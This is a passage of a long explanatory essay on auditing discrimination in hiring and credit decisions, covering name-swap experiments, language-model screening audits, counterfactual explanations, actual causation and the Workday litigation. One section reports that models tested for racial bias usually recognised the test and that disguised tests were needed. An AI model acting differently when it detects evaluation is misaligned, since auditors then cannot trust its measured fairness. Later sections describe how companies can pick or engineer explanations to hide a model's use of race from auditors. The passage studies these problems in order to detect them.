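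Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters repeated the design on a much larger scale in 2022, with about 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 companies. Comparing applications to the same employer, they found a gap of 1.6 percentage points in favour of white names. The two experiments covered different employers and jobs, so the smaller gap does not mean that discrimination had halved since 2004.

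### Language models in the recruiter's place

Gao and colleagues had 14 language models, released between May 2023 and April 2026, screen applicants for 6,006 real entry-level vacancies. They built pairs of applicants with identical education, work history, age and sex, and took the names from the two experiments on employers. Each model evaluated 24,024 pairs, answering "yes" or "no" on whether to advance each applicant to a phone screen.

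The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured white names. Across 24,024 pairs, it accepted only the white-named applicant in 953 and only the black-named one in 443. This gap of 2.12 percentage points is somewhat larger than the one among the Fortune 500 companies. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap. Two of the nine results are no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The pattern for sex was similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested favoured women, by as much as 5.80 points for Claude 3 Haiku.

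Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models and suspect that developers' efforts to align the later models caused it. But the older generation in their study is a single model, and they did not test this explanation.

The gaps also understate how often a name mattered. Llama-3.1-8B, which had the largest race gap, gave different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15 per cent of the total. The published gap implies that about 2,180 of these favoured the black name and 1,460 the white one, so the two effects mostly cancel out. Some of these differences may have nothing to do with race, since a model may react to one particular name, and swapping one white name for another might also have changed some answers. An auditor has to include such swaps as a control to find out how many.

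Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, included controls of this kind and found much less. They sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models: Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, or ranked four candidates. None of the 36 comparisons between racial groups planned in advance was statistically significant after correction. The closest to an effect was a 0.047-point rating advantage for black names.

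The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the different results.

| | Gao and colleagues | Vohra and Ravikiran |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 14, analysed separately | 5, mostly analysed together |
| Applications for jobs | Built for 6,006 real vacancies | 12 synthetic profiles |
| Names | Lists from the experiments on employers | 40 names from a database of how people perceive them |
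| Task | Yes or no | Yes or no, rating, or ranking |
| Black–white gap in yes-or-no hiring decisions | From 2.12 points for white names to 3.01 for black names | 0.2 points, not distinguishable from zero |

Both studies tested Qwen3.5-397B. Gao and colleagues found that it favoured black names by 1.04 points. If the other four models in the later study had no gap, a gap of that size in Qwen3.5-397B would produce an average gap of only about 0.2 points. The results may therefore conflict less than they seem to, and an employer who uses one model needs the figure for that model, not just the average.

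Audits that put different questions to models have found gaps in other directions. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites two. In one, hiring and salary recommendations, over 750,000 prompts, favoured white women's names. In the other, hiring emails favoured white over Hispanic applicants, though the pattern depended on the wording of the prompt. These results needn't contradict a callback gap that favours black names, because a model may be slightly more likely to recommend someone for an interview and still suggest a lower salary.

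Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the form of the question explains such disagreements. In an earlier study of charitable aid, models favoured minority claimants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. The researchers did not find this reversal in hiring, lending or triage, but they found that the first candidate on a list gained 0.11 places in the ranking, at least as large an effect as any they measured for race. One side test seemed to show a gap of 0.32 rating points against black names, but the researchers then noticed that those names were on weaker applications. When they compared names on the same applications, the gap was 0.01 points.

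A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. Vohra and Ravikiran showed the models four identical applications under names of different races and later asked what the request had been for. The models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89 per cent of the time. They had ranked all the identical applications equal, but this offers little reassurance because employers don't receive four identical applications. The researchers therefore hid the comparison by varying the quality of the applications, with each race appearing equally often at each level of quality. The models then mentioned a fairness test unprompted only 2 per cent of the time. With enough of these disguised rankings, the researchers could rule out a penalty for black job applicants of more than about 0.05 places in the ranking, but they could not rule out a similar penalty in lending or triage.

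An average difference of zero can hide large differences for individuals. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) tested résumés with Indian names, including surnames associated with the groups for which India reserves some university places and public jobs. Each résumé appeared in 80 versions, and there was no overall difference between names. But the model Nemotron gave one résumé for a senior legal post 78 points under the name Sneha Yadav and 55 under the name Sneha Jha, although both had initially scored 88. Because this is a single example picked from many, the 23-point gap may reflect a quirk of one name rather than a reaction to the group.

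There is also no agreed way to tell which model is the most biased. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) compared ten audit tools on ten models. The tools could detect bias, but they ranked the models differently. Their rankings agreed more than chance would predict only for age, and that agreement was weak. It was based on seven models, partly because two others had refused to answer the hiring questions about age. It also disappeared when the researchers excluded tools that gave the models nearly the same scores.

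### What else a name tells the reader

Names carry information about class as well as race. In an invented example, employers call back 12 per cent of applicants with white names typical of well-off families, 10 per cent with white names typical of poorer families, 11 per cent with black names typical of well-off families, and 8 per cent with black names typical of poorer ones. An audit that compared the first group with the last would report a gap of 4 percentage points, although the gap between white and black names of the same class is 1 point for well-off families and 2 for poorer ones.

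*How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?* (2017), by the sociologist S. Michael Gaddis, found that people were less likely to identify a name as black if highly educated black mothers often chose it. An experimenter who wants names that everyone recognises as black will therefore tend to pick names that also suggest a poorer family. *AgentFairBench* (2026), the benchmark from which Vohra and Ravikiran took their profiles, calls its names a deliberately coarse proxy for this reason. Vohra and Ravikiran admit that their design cannot separate race from class either. They also did not check how strongly each model associated each name with a race, so a model that did not make the association would look unbiased.

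Using many names keeps any single name from dominating the result. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) uses 320 first names, 40 for each of eight combinations of race and sex. It also gives men and women of the same racial group the same surname, so the surname cannot affect a comparison of the sexes. But if most of the 40 names in a group suggest the same social class, adding more like them will not remove the effect of class. The experimenter would have to choose names that suggest different classes within each race.

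Age is a similar problem, because names go in and out of fashion. If the white names on a list were popular a generation before the black ones, a recruiter may assume the white applicants are older. Gao and colleagues reduced this risk by giving both applicants in a pair the same stated age. But a 23-year-old with a name that few parents have chosen since the 1950s is still a little odd, and that might affect a recruiter's or model's decision.

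### When the name does not fit the résumé

If an experimenter changes only the name on Andre's résumé and keeps his address and diploma, the résumé will describe a kind of applicant the recruiter has rarely met. Mossé and colleagues make the same point about a résumé that lists Howard University, a historically black institution.

The clash can make the test too weak to detect discrimination. Suppose, again with invented figures, that half of all applicants are black. Andre's name is nine times as common among black applicants as among white ones, and his combination of school and address is 20 times as common. If names are unrelated to schools and addresses within each group, the odds that he is black are 9 × 20 = 180 to 1. If the experimenter substitutes a name that is nine times as common among white applicants, the odds that he is black are still 20 to 9, a probability of 69 per cent.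 The test then compares someone who is almost certainly black with someone who is probably black, and even a recruiter who discriminates heavily may treat the two similarly.

There is evidence that language models can pick up such signals. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites a study of nine open-weight models in which the prose of résumés still revealed demographic identity after researchers had removed identifying details. It also cites work showing that models make racist decisions based on dialect alone. A new name on a real résumé may therefore contradict much of the rest of the text.

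Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment offers indirect evidence about human readers. Mossé and colleagues report that a better résumé increased callbacks more for white names than for black ones, so employers did not judge the rest of the résumé independently and then subtract a fixed penalty for the name. This doesn't show that unlikely combinations were the reason, because employers might, for example, have stopped reading after seeing a black name.

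Vohra and Ravikiran avoided most of the clash by using profiles without demographic details, on which almost any name is plausible. But real résumés mention schools, neighbourhoods and clubs, and a model that ignores the name on a bare profile might still penalise someone for belonging to a black students' association. An experimenter could measure the clash by pairing each name with both a typical and an untypical school and checking whether the effect of the name changes. None of these audits did so, so it is unclear how much of any published gap, or of any failure to find one, is due to combinations of name and background that rarely occur. The same doubt applies when someone tests a model on any other combination that was not in its training data.

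### Auditing one decision at a time

Name-swap studies mostly use invented applicants. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, proposes a method for real ones. An auditor first divides the features into "merit" features, such as education and experience, and protected attributes with their close proxies. The auditor then sets the second group to the values of a privileged group, leaves the merit features alone and runs the system again. If s(x) is the applicant's score and s(x<sub>P→0</sub>) the score after the change, the shift is

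Δ(x) = s(x) − s(x<sub>P→0</sub>).

A negative shift means the protected features lowered the score. The method flags a decision if the two scores fall on different sides of the pass mark.

Barach tested it on two models trained for the purpose. One used the Adult dataset of census records and treated an income above $50,000 as a successful application. In one case, a woman from a racial minority scored 28.1 and failed, but scored 66.3 and passed after the test changed her protected features. The explanation attributes 9.8 points to her sex, 7.2 to her age and 4.5 to her race. These add up to 21.5 rather than the full shift of 38.1 because the explanation comes from a simpler linear approximation of the model.

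The main results are less informative than they look. Barach reports that the size of the shift identifies changed decisions with an accuracy measure of 0.963, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guesswork. But the study defines a biased decision as one that changes when the auditor resets the protected features, which is exactly what the method calculates. It also reports that reviewing the 5 per cent of decisions with the largest shifts would find 55 per cent of the people who were, by this definition, wrongly rejected. These rejections made up only 0.9 per cent of decisions, and the two scores already identify all of them, so a reviewer could start with that list.

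Resetting the protected features to a baseline of supposedly privileged values changed 8.0 per cent of decisions, so about 7.1 per cent of all decisions must have changed from approval to refusal. The model originally approved 12.8 per cent of people. More than half of those approved therefore succeeded only because some protected feature was more favourable than its baseline value. Age may be the reason. The study follows American employment law in counting people over 40 as disadvantaged, but older people often earn more.

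Barach writes that the audit needs "neither a similarity metric nor a causal model, only query access". This is correct for testing how the model responds to altered inputs, and Barach explicitly makes no claim about causes in the real world.

Someone must still decide which features to reset. Suppose a system gives an applicant one point for every weekly hour in their last job, plus ten points for being a man, and the pass mark is 45. A woman who worked 30 hours scores 30. If the auditor changes only her sex, she scores 40 and still fails, so the method does not flag her. But women more often reduce their hours to care for children, so the auditor might treat short hours as a proxy for sex and also reset hers to a typical man's 40. She then scores 50, and the method flags her. To choose between these two audits of the same model, the auditor needs a view about why women work fewer hours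 and whether an employer may penalize them for it.

Barach counted hours worked and education as merit. Correcting every flagged decision in the Adult data raised women's approval rate from 8 per cent of men's to only 45 per cent. As a rule of thumb, American regulators treat a ratio below 80 per cent as a disparity that needs explaining. Barach attributes the remaining gap to merit features that are correlated with sex, and recommends examining them. To do that, an auditor again has to ask what causes what.

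### Who can run the tests

Gao and colleagues could test 14 models because anyone can pay to use them. Job applicants usually face a commercial product that they cannot query, as in *Mobley v. Workday*, a case before a federal court in California. Workday sells recruitment software, and Derek Mobley, a black man over 40 with a disability, sued it in February 2023. Mobley alleges that companies using its tools rejected him for more than 100 jobs, as Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*. Workday denies wrongdoing. It says its tools assess qualifications and its customers decide whom to reject. The court has made no finding of discrimination.

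Mobley's résumé lists Morehouse College, a historically black college, and the plaintiffs argue that this could have indicated his race. A name swap would leave Morehouse on the résumé. It would also be a poor test of the remaining claims, because the judge rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate and let the case continue on disparate impact. A tool that doesn't use names would pass every name-swap test and could still turn away far more black applicants than white ones.

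The plaintiffs have had trouble getting the data for either kind of test. On 29 May 2026 a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over its own bias-testing data. The judge held that attorney-client privilege protects the data because Workday's lawyers had selected it, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. CDF Labor Law (2026) adds that Workday does not have to produce its customers' applicant data either, because the customers own it under their contracts with Workday.

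The plaintiffs could ask the employers instead. But in January 2026 the US District Court for the Northern District of California, in its *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026), criticised their lawyers for not having subpoenaed any third parties three months after receiving Workday's customer list.

In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to let them sue on behalf of classes of applicants. Workday opposed this on 10 November, and the court will hear the matter on 9 March 2027. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the company's arguments. Workday says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, which is missing from the data they obtained, and gave no opinion on causation. It also says that applicants report the same rejections and silence whether or not the employer had switched on one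 of the disputed features, which 112 employers had done and nearly 500 had not.

That argument points to a limit on what outsiders can learn, whether or not the court accepts it. They could send fictitious applications to an employer, as Bertrand and Mullainathan did, but they would see only the final response and could not tell whether software or a person had produced it. Workday could run both versions of an application through its software and compare the scores. An employer could do the same with its own settings, which matters because more than 11,500 organisations use the software and each configures it differently. New York City requires employers to commission a yearly independent audit of automated hiring tools. As Barach notes, these audits must report selection rates and the ratios between groups, so an employer can comply without running a name-swap test.

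## Decisions with more than one sufficient cause

Suppose a lender refuses all women (A = 0) and anyone who earns less than $50,000 a year. The woman who earns $45,000 applies and is refused. The lender would still have refused her if she had been a man with the same income, or a woman with a higher one. By the but-for test, neither her sex nor her income caused the refusal, even though the lender has an explicit rule against women.

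A decision is overdetermined when two or more causes are present and each is enough to produce it. A prisoner's death is overdetermined in the same way if two riflemen shoot him and either bullet would have killed him.

An attribute flip would expose the lender if an auditor tried it on women who earn $50,000 or more, because each of them would get the loan as a man. It fails only for women who earn less, whom the lender would refuse even as men. Recomputing the applicant's income doesn't reveal the rule against women either. Under the earlier equation she would have earned $55,000 as a man, so this lender would have approved her, but so would a lender that looks only at income.

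### Halpern and Pearl's definition of an actual cause

In 2005 Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition of "actual cause" that can deal with such cases. It asks whether the outcome would have depended on the suspected cause if some other facts had been different. They call these altered facts a contingency. Given a structural causal model, X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

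1. X = x and the outcome both occurred.
2. Under some contingency, changing X would have prevented the outcome. If X stays at x, the outcome must still occur, even if only part of the contingency holds and even if other variables keep their actual values.
3. X contains nothing unnecessary. (X may be a single variable or several together.)

For the woman who earns $45,000, the contingency can be an income of $60,000. With that income, she would get the loan as a man but not as a woman. She would also be refused as a woman with her actual income, so her sex meets the second condition and is an actual cause of the refusal. Her income is also an actual cause, because a man would get the loan with $60,000 but not with $45,000.

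Halpern proposed a stricter version in 2015, in which a contingency may only hold variables at their actual values. This rules out an income of $60,000. Neither her sex nor her income is then a cause by itself, but the two together are, because changing both would have led to an approval. Her sex is therefore part of a cause, so it contributed to the refusal under both versions.

The answer can depend on how the lender's software works inside. Suppose it checks income first and stops as soon as an applicant fails. The woman is refused for her income before the line of code that refuses women runs, so under both versions of the definition her income is the only cause. If the software checks sex first, her sex is the only cause. The two programs make the same decision about every possible applicant, so nobody could tell them apart by submitting applications. It would be strange if a woman's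 complaint depended on the order of two lines of code, and a court might reasonably prefer to ask whether the lender had a rule against women.

### Motivating factors in American employment law

The US Supreme Court addressed overdetermination in employment law in 1989, in the case of Ann Hopkins, whom the accounting firm Price Waterhouse had not made a partner. Some partners had criticised her in terms that reflected stereotypes about women, but others had complained about how she treated staff. The Court held that if sex had played a motivating part in the decision, the employer could still avoid liability by proving that it would have made the same decision even if it had ignored her sex.

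Congress changed this in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. An employer now violates Title VII if a protected attribute was a motivating factor in a decision, even if other factors also motivated the decision. Suppose an employer rejects all women and anyone with less than five years' experience, and a woman with three years' experience applies. She can show that sex was a motivating factor without showing that a man with three years' experience would have got the job.

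The court applies the but-for test again when it decides what she receives. If the employer proves that it would have rejected her regardless of her sex, the court can declare that the employer broke the law, order it to stop, and make it pay her lawyers, but cannot award her damages or order the employer to hire her. In this example, the employer could use an attribute flip to prove that it would have rejected her anyway.

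The standard also has a narrow scope. The Supreme Court declined to extend it to age discrimination claims in 2009 and to retaliation claims in 2013. The standard would not help the woman who wanted a loan, because Title VII covers employment and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has no equivalent provision. A black borrower who relied on the 1866 statute about contracts would have to satisfy the but-for test, as Byron Allen had to.

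The motive for a decision is also harder to identify when nobody wrote the rule. The employer in the example chose to reject women, but a model trained on past decisions may have learned to reject them without anyone intending it. Evidence of this would have to come from tests of the model.

### Fifty-six explanations for one refusal

A counterfactual explanation can succeed where the but-for test fails, because it may change several features at once. The lender could tell the woman who earns $45,000 that it would have approved her if she had been a man earning $50,000. This is a minimal counterfactual, meaning that its changes reverse the decision and all of them are needed to do so. Every minimal counterfactual for her includes a change of sex, so any complete and honest explanation of this kind would reveal the rule.

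Other models leave more choice. Suppose a bank checks ten risk flags, such as a recent default or a short employment history, and refuses anyone with six or more. One flag marks people who live in a certain district and in practice stands in for race. An applicant has eight flags, including that one. Removing one or two leaves at least six, so the bank would still refuse. Removing any three leaves five, and the bank would approve. The number of ways to choose three flags out of eight is

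8 × 7 × 6 / (3 × 2 × 1) = 56,

so the refusal has 56 minimal counterfactuals. To count those that include the district flag, we choose the other two from the remaining seven, which gives 21. The other 35 leave it out.

All 56 statements are true, and the eight flags contributed equally. Under the but-for test, no flag is a cause, because removing any one of them leaves the decision unchanged. Under Halpern and Pearl's 2005 definition, each flag is an actual cause, because removing two others would make it decisive. Under Halpern's 2015 version, the causes are the 56 sets of three flags, so an applicant who receives one explanation learns about one cause out of 56.

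A bank that wants to conceal the role of race can pick any of the 35 explanations that omit the district flag. If a second flag stands in for sex, 20 explanations omit both. The bank could hide any five of the eight flags by naming the other three.

### How much explanations disagree in practice

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, trained a gradient boosted tree, a common kind of model, to predict who was a bad credit risk in a 20-feature dataset of German credit applicants. They found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each individual. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, suggest that a complex model could allow thousands.

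The explanations also depend on which model the bank uses. Bordt and colleagues trained a second model, a logistic regression, on the same data. It was right about 74 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for the first. For a typical person about whom the two models agreed, fewer than half of the explanations that worked for the first model also worked for the second. On a breast cancer dataset, a linear model had many explanations that changed just one feature, while a random forest with a similarly low error had none.

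Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023), in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, compared algorithms on one refused applicant from a set of Australian credit data. They mention ten algorithms, but their results list nine, one of which found no explanation. The other eight gave these answers:

| Algorithm | Number of features changed (out of 14) | Changes sex? |
|---|---|---|
| SEDC | 1 (bank account) | No |
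| DiCE | 1 (other investments) | No |
| CBR | 2 (bank account, time at residence) | No |
| NICE, version favouring few changes | 4 | No |
| NICE, version favouring small changes | 5 | No |
| NICE, version favouring plausibility | 7 | No |
| NICE, basic version | 8 | No |
| WIT | 14 | Yes |

Several of these counterfactuals are not minimal. SEDC reversed the decision by changing only the entry for the bank account, and CBR made the same change plus an unnecessary one. WIT changed every feature, including the bank account, so its change to the sex feature does not show that sex mattered.

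The largest comparison is by Brughmans, Melis and Martens (2023), in *Disagreement Amongst Counterfactual Explanations*. They trained a random forest and a neural network on each of 40 datasets, then explained 200 decisions by each model with ten counterfactual algorithms and two other explanation methods, producing 192,000 explanations.

Counterfactual algorithms can disagree about how to explain the same decision. In one example, a model predicted that a 26-year-old Native American woman from American census records earned less than $50,000. Nine of the ten counterfactual algorithms found an explanation. Four changed her race, two changed her sex, and three changed neither. A company that wanted to hide its use of race or sex could choose one of those three.

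To measure how easy this is in general, Brughmans and colleagues calculated the share of features that at least one explanation leaves out. Let F be the set of all features, and E₁ to Eₙ the sets of features changed by n different explanations. The share is

|(F \ E₁) ∪ (F \ E₂) ∪ … ∪ (F \ Eₙ)| / |F|,

where F \ E₁ means the features in F that are not in E₁. Across the ten algorithms it averaged 99.6 per cent for both kinds of model. For almost any feature a company might want to hide, some algorithm gave an explanation without it.

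The figure is less dramatic than it looks, because most explanations are short. A single explanation that changes three features out of 20 already leaves out 85 per cent of them, including any that the model ignores. The measure also treats each feature separately, so it doesn't show how often a company could keep race, sex and every proxy for them out of the same explanation.

Brughmans and colleagues also measured how many features a company could choose to include in an explanation. On average, 62 per cent of the features appeared in at least one explanation for the random forests and 63 per cent for the neural networks. For the four algorithms that aim only for small or few changes, the shares were 37 and 36 per cent. Algorithms that also try to find realistic people change more features at once, which gives a company more to choose from but also produces more changes that may be unnecessary.

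Picking one explanation is not necessarily dishonest. In interviews that Brughmans and colleagues cite, 84 per cent of practitioners said they regularly encountered disagreements between explanation methods. They had no principled way to resolve these disagreements and used the method they knew best.

### When a change of race is evidence

Wachter and colleagues recognised in 2017 that if a counterfactual explanation changes someone's race, the decision about that person depended on race. They also recognised that an explanation that leaves race unchanged is no evidence that race was irrelevant, because an explanation describes only some of the facts on which the decision depended.

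They found both situations in a neural network that predicted law students' grades from race, earlier grades and entrance-exam scores. For five students, they asked what would have to change for the network to predict an average grade. When they restricted race to the two values in the data, the explanations changed race to white for both black students and left it unchanged for the three white students. A white student who saw only their own explanation would have had no reason to suspect that the network used race.

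The positive half of the rule requires the change of race to be necessary. Wachter and colleagues limited their claim to explanations found with the kinds of distance measure they used. The closest such explanation cannot contain an unnecessary change, since undoing it would bring the imagined person closer to the real one. But algorithms do not always find the closest explanation. In the census example, two of the explanations that changed the woman's race also gave her a capital gain of $8,614. Two others showed that this capital gain was enough on its own, so the first two are not evidence about whether race affected the decision.

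In *Algorithmic Explanations as Ad Opportunities*, Greene, Martens and colleagues (2023) define a counterfactual explanation as irreducible, meaning that no smaller subset of its changes would reverse the decision. They use the term "spam explanation" for an explanation that a company has padded with unnecessary features.

An auditor can check an explanation that changes race by restoring the person's actual race, keeping the other changes and running the model again. If the model still approves, the change of race was unnecessary, but if it refuses, race makes a difference once the other changes are in place. When the explanation is irreducible, this is the same reasoning as in Halpern and Pearl's 2005 definition, with the other changes as the contingency, and it establishes that race contributed to the model's original refusal. As Wachter and colleagues note, this does not by itself prove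 illegal discrimination, because the law may sometimes allow a justification.

No similar check works for an explanation that doesn't mention race. A person who receives one of the 35 explanations that omit the district flag could confirm that everything in it is true and still know nothing about the flag.

### Why companies might choose a misleading explanation

When a decision has more than one sufficient cause, the importance of which one is given as the explanation depends on who chooses it and why. Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative situations, such as a company debugging its own model, from adversarial ones, such as a customer contesting a refused loan. Several explanations can help everyone in a cooperative situation find the problem, but in an adversarial one the bank gains nothing by choosing an explanation that the customer could use against it.

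Goethals and colleagues describe several ways a company can choose which explanation to give without altering the model or the data. It can switch to another explanation method or change the settings of the one it uses. Some explanation algorithms also contain a random element, so the company can rerun them until it likes the result. The explanation it sends is still technically correct.

Hiding discrimination, which researchers call fairwashing, is only one possible motive for choosing one explanation over another. Greene and colleagues imagine a platform that sells advertising space beside explanations. A rejected job applicant might learn that knowing Python would have secured an interview, and see an advertisement for a Python course. The employer would then have a financial reason to prefer explanations that name something advertisers want to sell.

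Even a company that wants to help may leave out the feature that counted most, as in the earlier example of the applicant with a serious default. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh imagine a bank that refuses a 65-year-old a loan mainly because of age. One explanation is that someone five to ten years younger would have received the loan. Another is that the applicant would have received it with $50,000 less debt and $20,000 more income a year. Many researchers would prefer the second explanation because the applicant can act on it, but it conceals the role of age.

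The same problem arises with race and sex in general. Algorithms designed for recourse often exclude features that people cannot change. An explanation from such an algorithm will never mention race directly, however much the model relies on it. For this reason, Sullivan and Kasirzadeh argue that helping people understand a decision should take priority over recourse. A company could also provide one explanation for each purpose if it labelled them clearly.

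### Models trained to mislead the search

A company can select from the explanations that an algorithm finds. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021) showed that a company could also train a model so that the algorithm finds the wrong ones.

Many algorithms look for a counterfactual by starting from the person's actual features and making small adjustments, each of which improves the result a little. They stop when no small adjustment helps, so they may settle on a distant counterfactual and miss a nearer one. Starting from slightly different features can lead to a different counterfactual.

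Slack and colleagues imagined an auditor who compares how much men and women would have to change to get a loan. A model looks fair if the average distance between a person's actual features and the counterfactual explanation is about the same for both groups. The researchers trained neural networks that passed this audit but gave the favoured group a much easier, hidden route to a loan. During training, they also found a small change that, when added to a favoured person's features before the search, made the search end at a much closer point.

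In one illustration, a woman and a man who have been refused loans receive similar explanations. To get the loan, the man would have to be 2.5 years older, borrow $210 less and take two months longer to repay. If the company adds half a year to his age before searching for an explanation, he is told he would only have to borrow $15 less and take one month longer. The company could secretly do this for men, and an auditor who ran the ordinary search would not find out.

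The researchers tested the method on the German credit data, with women as the disadvantaged group, and on data about violent crime in American communities, with mostly black communities as the disadvantaged group. They used four search methods, including the one proposed by Wachter and colleagues. For the favoured group, the alteration reduced the distance between the actual features and the explanation by a factor of between 1.8 and 20.1.

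The largest effect came from Wachter and colleagues' method on the crime data. The average required change was 35.7 for mostly black communities and 35.3 for the others, so the model looked fair. With the alteration, the average for the others fell to 1.8. The manipulation barely affected accuracy in most cases. On the crime data, the ordinary model was right 81.2 per cent of the time and the manipulated ones between 77.9 and 81.1 per cent. The concealment was not always complete. With DiCE on the same data, the two groups' averages differed by about 7, which an attentive auditor might notice.

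Slack and colleagues also tried some defences on the crime data:

- Adding random noise to the starting point reduced the advantage from the alteration to a factor of 1.2. But the model trained against this version of the search was right only 75.3 per cent of the time.
- Letting the search change fewer of the 99 features made the manipulation less effective with little loss of accuracy. An auditor who does this might also exclude the feature that would have revealed discrimination.
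- Using a smaller network helped too, but accuracy fell from about 80 to 72 per cent.

The attack assumes the company knows which search method the auditor will use. The researchers think this is realistic because public agencies often publish their tests. They tested the attack only on neural networks and on searches that proceed by small improvements, so it may not work on other models or against search methods that are guaranteed to find the closest explanation.

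If companies may use any explanation algorithm, they can pick the one that gives the most convenient explanation, but if a regulator prescribes one, a company can train its model so that the algorithm produces misleading explanations. A regulator could prescribe the method for customers' explanations and keep the details of its own audits secret, but companies would then find it harder to know in advance whether they complied.

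### Giving several explanations

Wachter and colleagues proposed that companies give people several different counterfactual explanations, partly because the closest one might name something the person cannot change. *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, 2020) presents DiCE, an algorithm that searches at once for a set of explanations that reverse the decision, stay close to the person's actual data, and differ from one another.

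To measure how much the explanations differ, DiCE arranges them in a table of similarities. The similarity of two explanations at distance d is 1/(1 + d), so identical ones score 1. The diversity of the set is the determinant of this table, a number that falls to zero if any two explanations are the same. For two explanations it is

1 − 1/(1 + d)².

At a distance of 1 the diversity is 0.75, and at a distance of 3 it is about 0.94. The user chooses how much weight to give diversity relative to closeness. A high weight on diversity can produce explanations that involve large changes or changes to many features, and the person may find these explanations useless. Mothilal and colleagues found that some of the resulting explanations changed race or gender, and suggested that developers and auditors could use such explanations to discover bias.

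In the example with ten risk flags, three explanations are enough to mention all eight of the applicant's flags. The first can name three flags, the second another three, and the third the remaining two plus any other. Even if the bank drew three of the 56 explanations at random, the chance that at least one would include the district flag is about 76 per cent.

But varied explanations offer little protection if the bank chooses them. It can give one explanation that names the first three of the seven other flags, a second that names the next three, and a third that names the seventh and two already mentioned, so that none of them mentions the district. A rule that requires several explanations would therefore also need to specify how the company must find them, or require that together they cover every feature that contributed to the decision.

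Giving every explanation is rarely practical. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) notes that the number of explanations may grow exponentially with the number of features, and that people may prefer simple explanations. If we double every number in the flag example, the bank refuses anyone with 12 or more of 20 flags, and the applicant has 16. The applicant then has 4,368 minimal counterfactuals, each clearing five flags.

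One response is to have software choose which explanation the applicant receives. *A multi-criteria approach for selecting an explanation from the set of counterfactuals* (2024) collects explanations from nine algorithms and selects one according to several criteria. The applicant doesn't have to read a long list of explanations, but somebody must choose the criteria, and the applicant again receives a single explanation that may omit race.

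Another approach is to summarise many explanations as a score for each feature. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (2023) does this for a related kind of explanation, a minimal set of facts that guarantees the decision whatever the other facts are. Any six of the applicant's eight flags are enough to guarantee a refusal, which gives 28 such sets. Each flag, including the district flag, belongs to 21 of them, so a score based on this count would correctly show that all eight contributed equally. The applicant would no longer learn what to change, but the bank could not hide the district flag by choosing a set that omits it.

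Each additional explanation also makes the model easier to reconstruct, as the example of salary and savings showed, and *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) warns that people could use counterfactuals to steal it. Some algorithms use real people's records from the training data as counterfactuals, so several explanations could reveal several people's records. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) cites research on copying models and on linking explanations to individuals.

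The case for disclosure is therefore stronger when the recipient is an auditor or a court. Bordt and colleagues go further and advise auditors who can query the model to ignore the company's explanations and test its decisions directly, though they add that researchers still need to establish how much such tests can reveal. In the flag example, the auditor could take people with exactly six flags, including the one for the district, and remove that flag. The model would then approve all of them. For the applicant with eight flags, removing the district flag would change the decision only after the auditor had removed two others.

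## How a search for the smallest change produces impossible people

If a model uses ten risk flags, an auditor can list every set of changes that reverses a refusal. Features such as income can take too many values for that, so a computer has to search for a small change. Wachter and colleagues described such a search in 2017. Researchers often use it as the baseline for newer methods, according to *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025). The search can find a change that reverses the model's decision but produces a description of a person who could not exist.

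### Closeness and the target score

Training a model means adjusting its internal weights until its predictions fit past records. The search keeps those weights fixed and adjusts the person's features instead. Let x be the person's actual features, x′ the altered ones, f(x′) the model's score for them and y′ the score we want. The search looks for the x′ that makes

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

as small as possible. The first part grows as the score misses the target, and the second, d, is the distance between the altered person and the real one. The weight λ determines how much a miss counts compared with distance.

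The woman earns $45,000, and the lender approves anyone earning $50,000. If the score is her income in thousands of dollars and the distance is the change in that figure, the best x′ is 50 − 1/(2λ) for any λ of at least 0.1. When λ is 0.1, this is 45, so the search leaves her income unchanged and misses the target. When λ is 1 it is 49.5, and when λ is 10 it is 49.95. Wachter and colleagues therefore increase λ step by step until the score is close enough to the target. They also start the search from several random points and keep the best result.

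Which features change depends on how distance is measured. The applicant with a $75,000 salary and $25,000 in savings needs 25,000 more points, and each dollar of savings adds five points, compared with one for each dollar of salary. If d is the ordinary straight-line distance, the closest solution adds $962 to the salary and $4,808 to the savings. If d is the sum of the changes, the closest solution adds $5,000 to the savings and nothing to the salary. Straight-line distance favours several small changes over one large one, while the sum tends to leave most features unchanged, which makes the explanation shorter.

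Wachter and colleagues recommend the sum, after dividing each change by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD):

d(x, x′) = Σ |x<sub>k</sub> − x′<sub>k</sub>| / MAD<sub>k</sub>.

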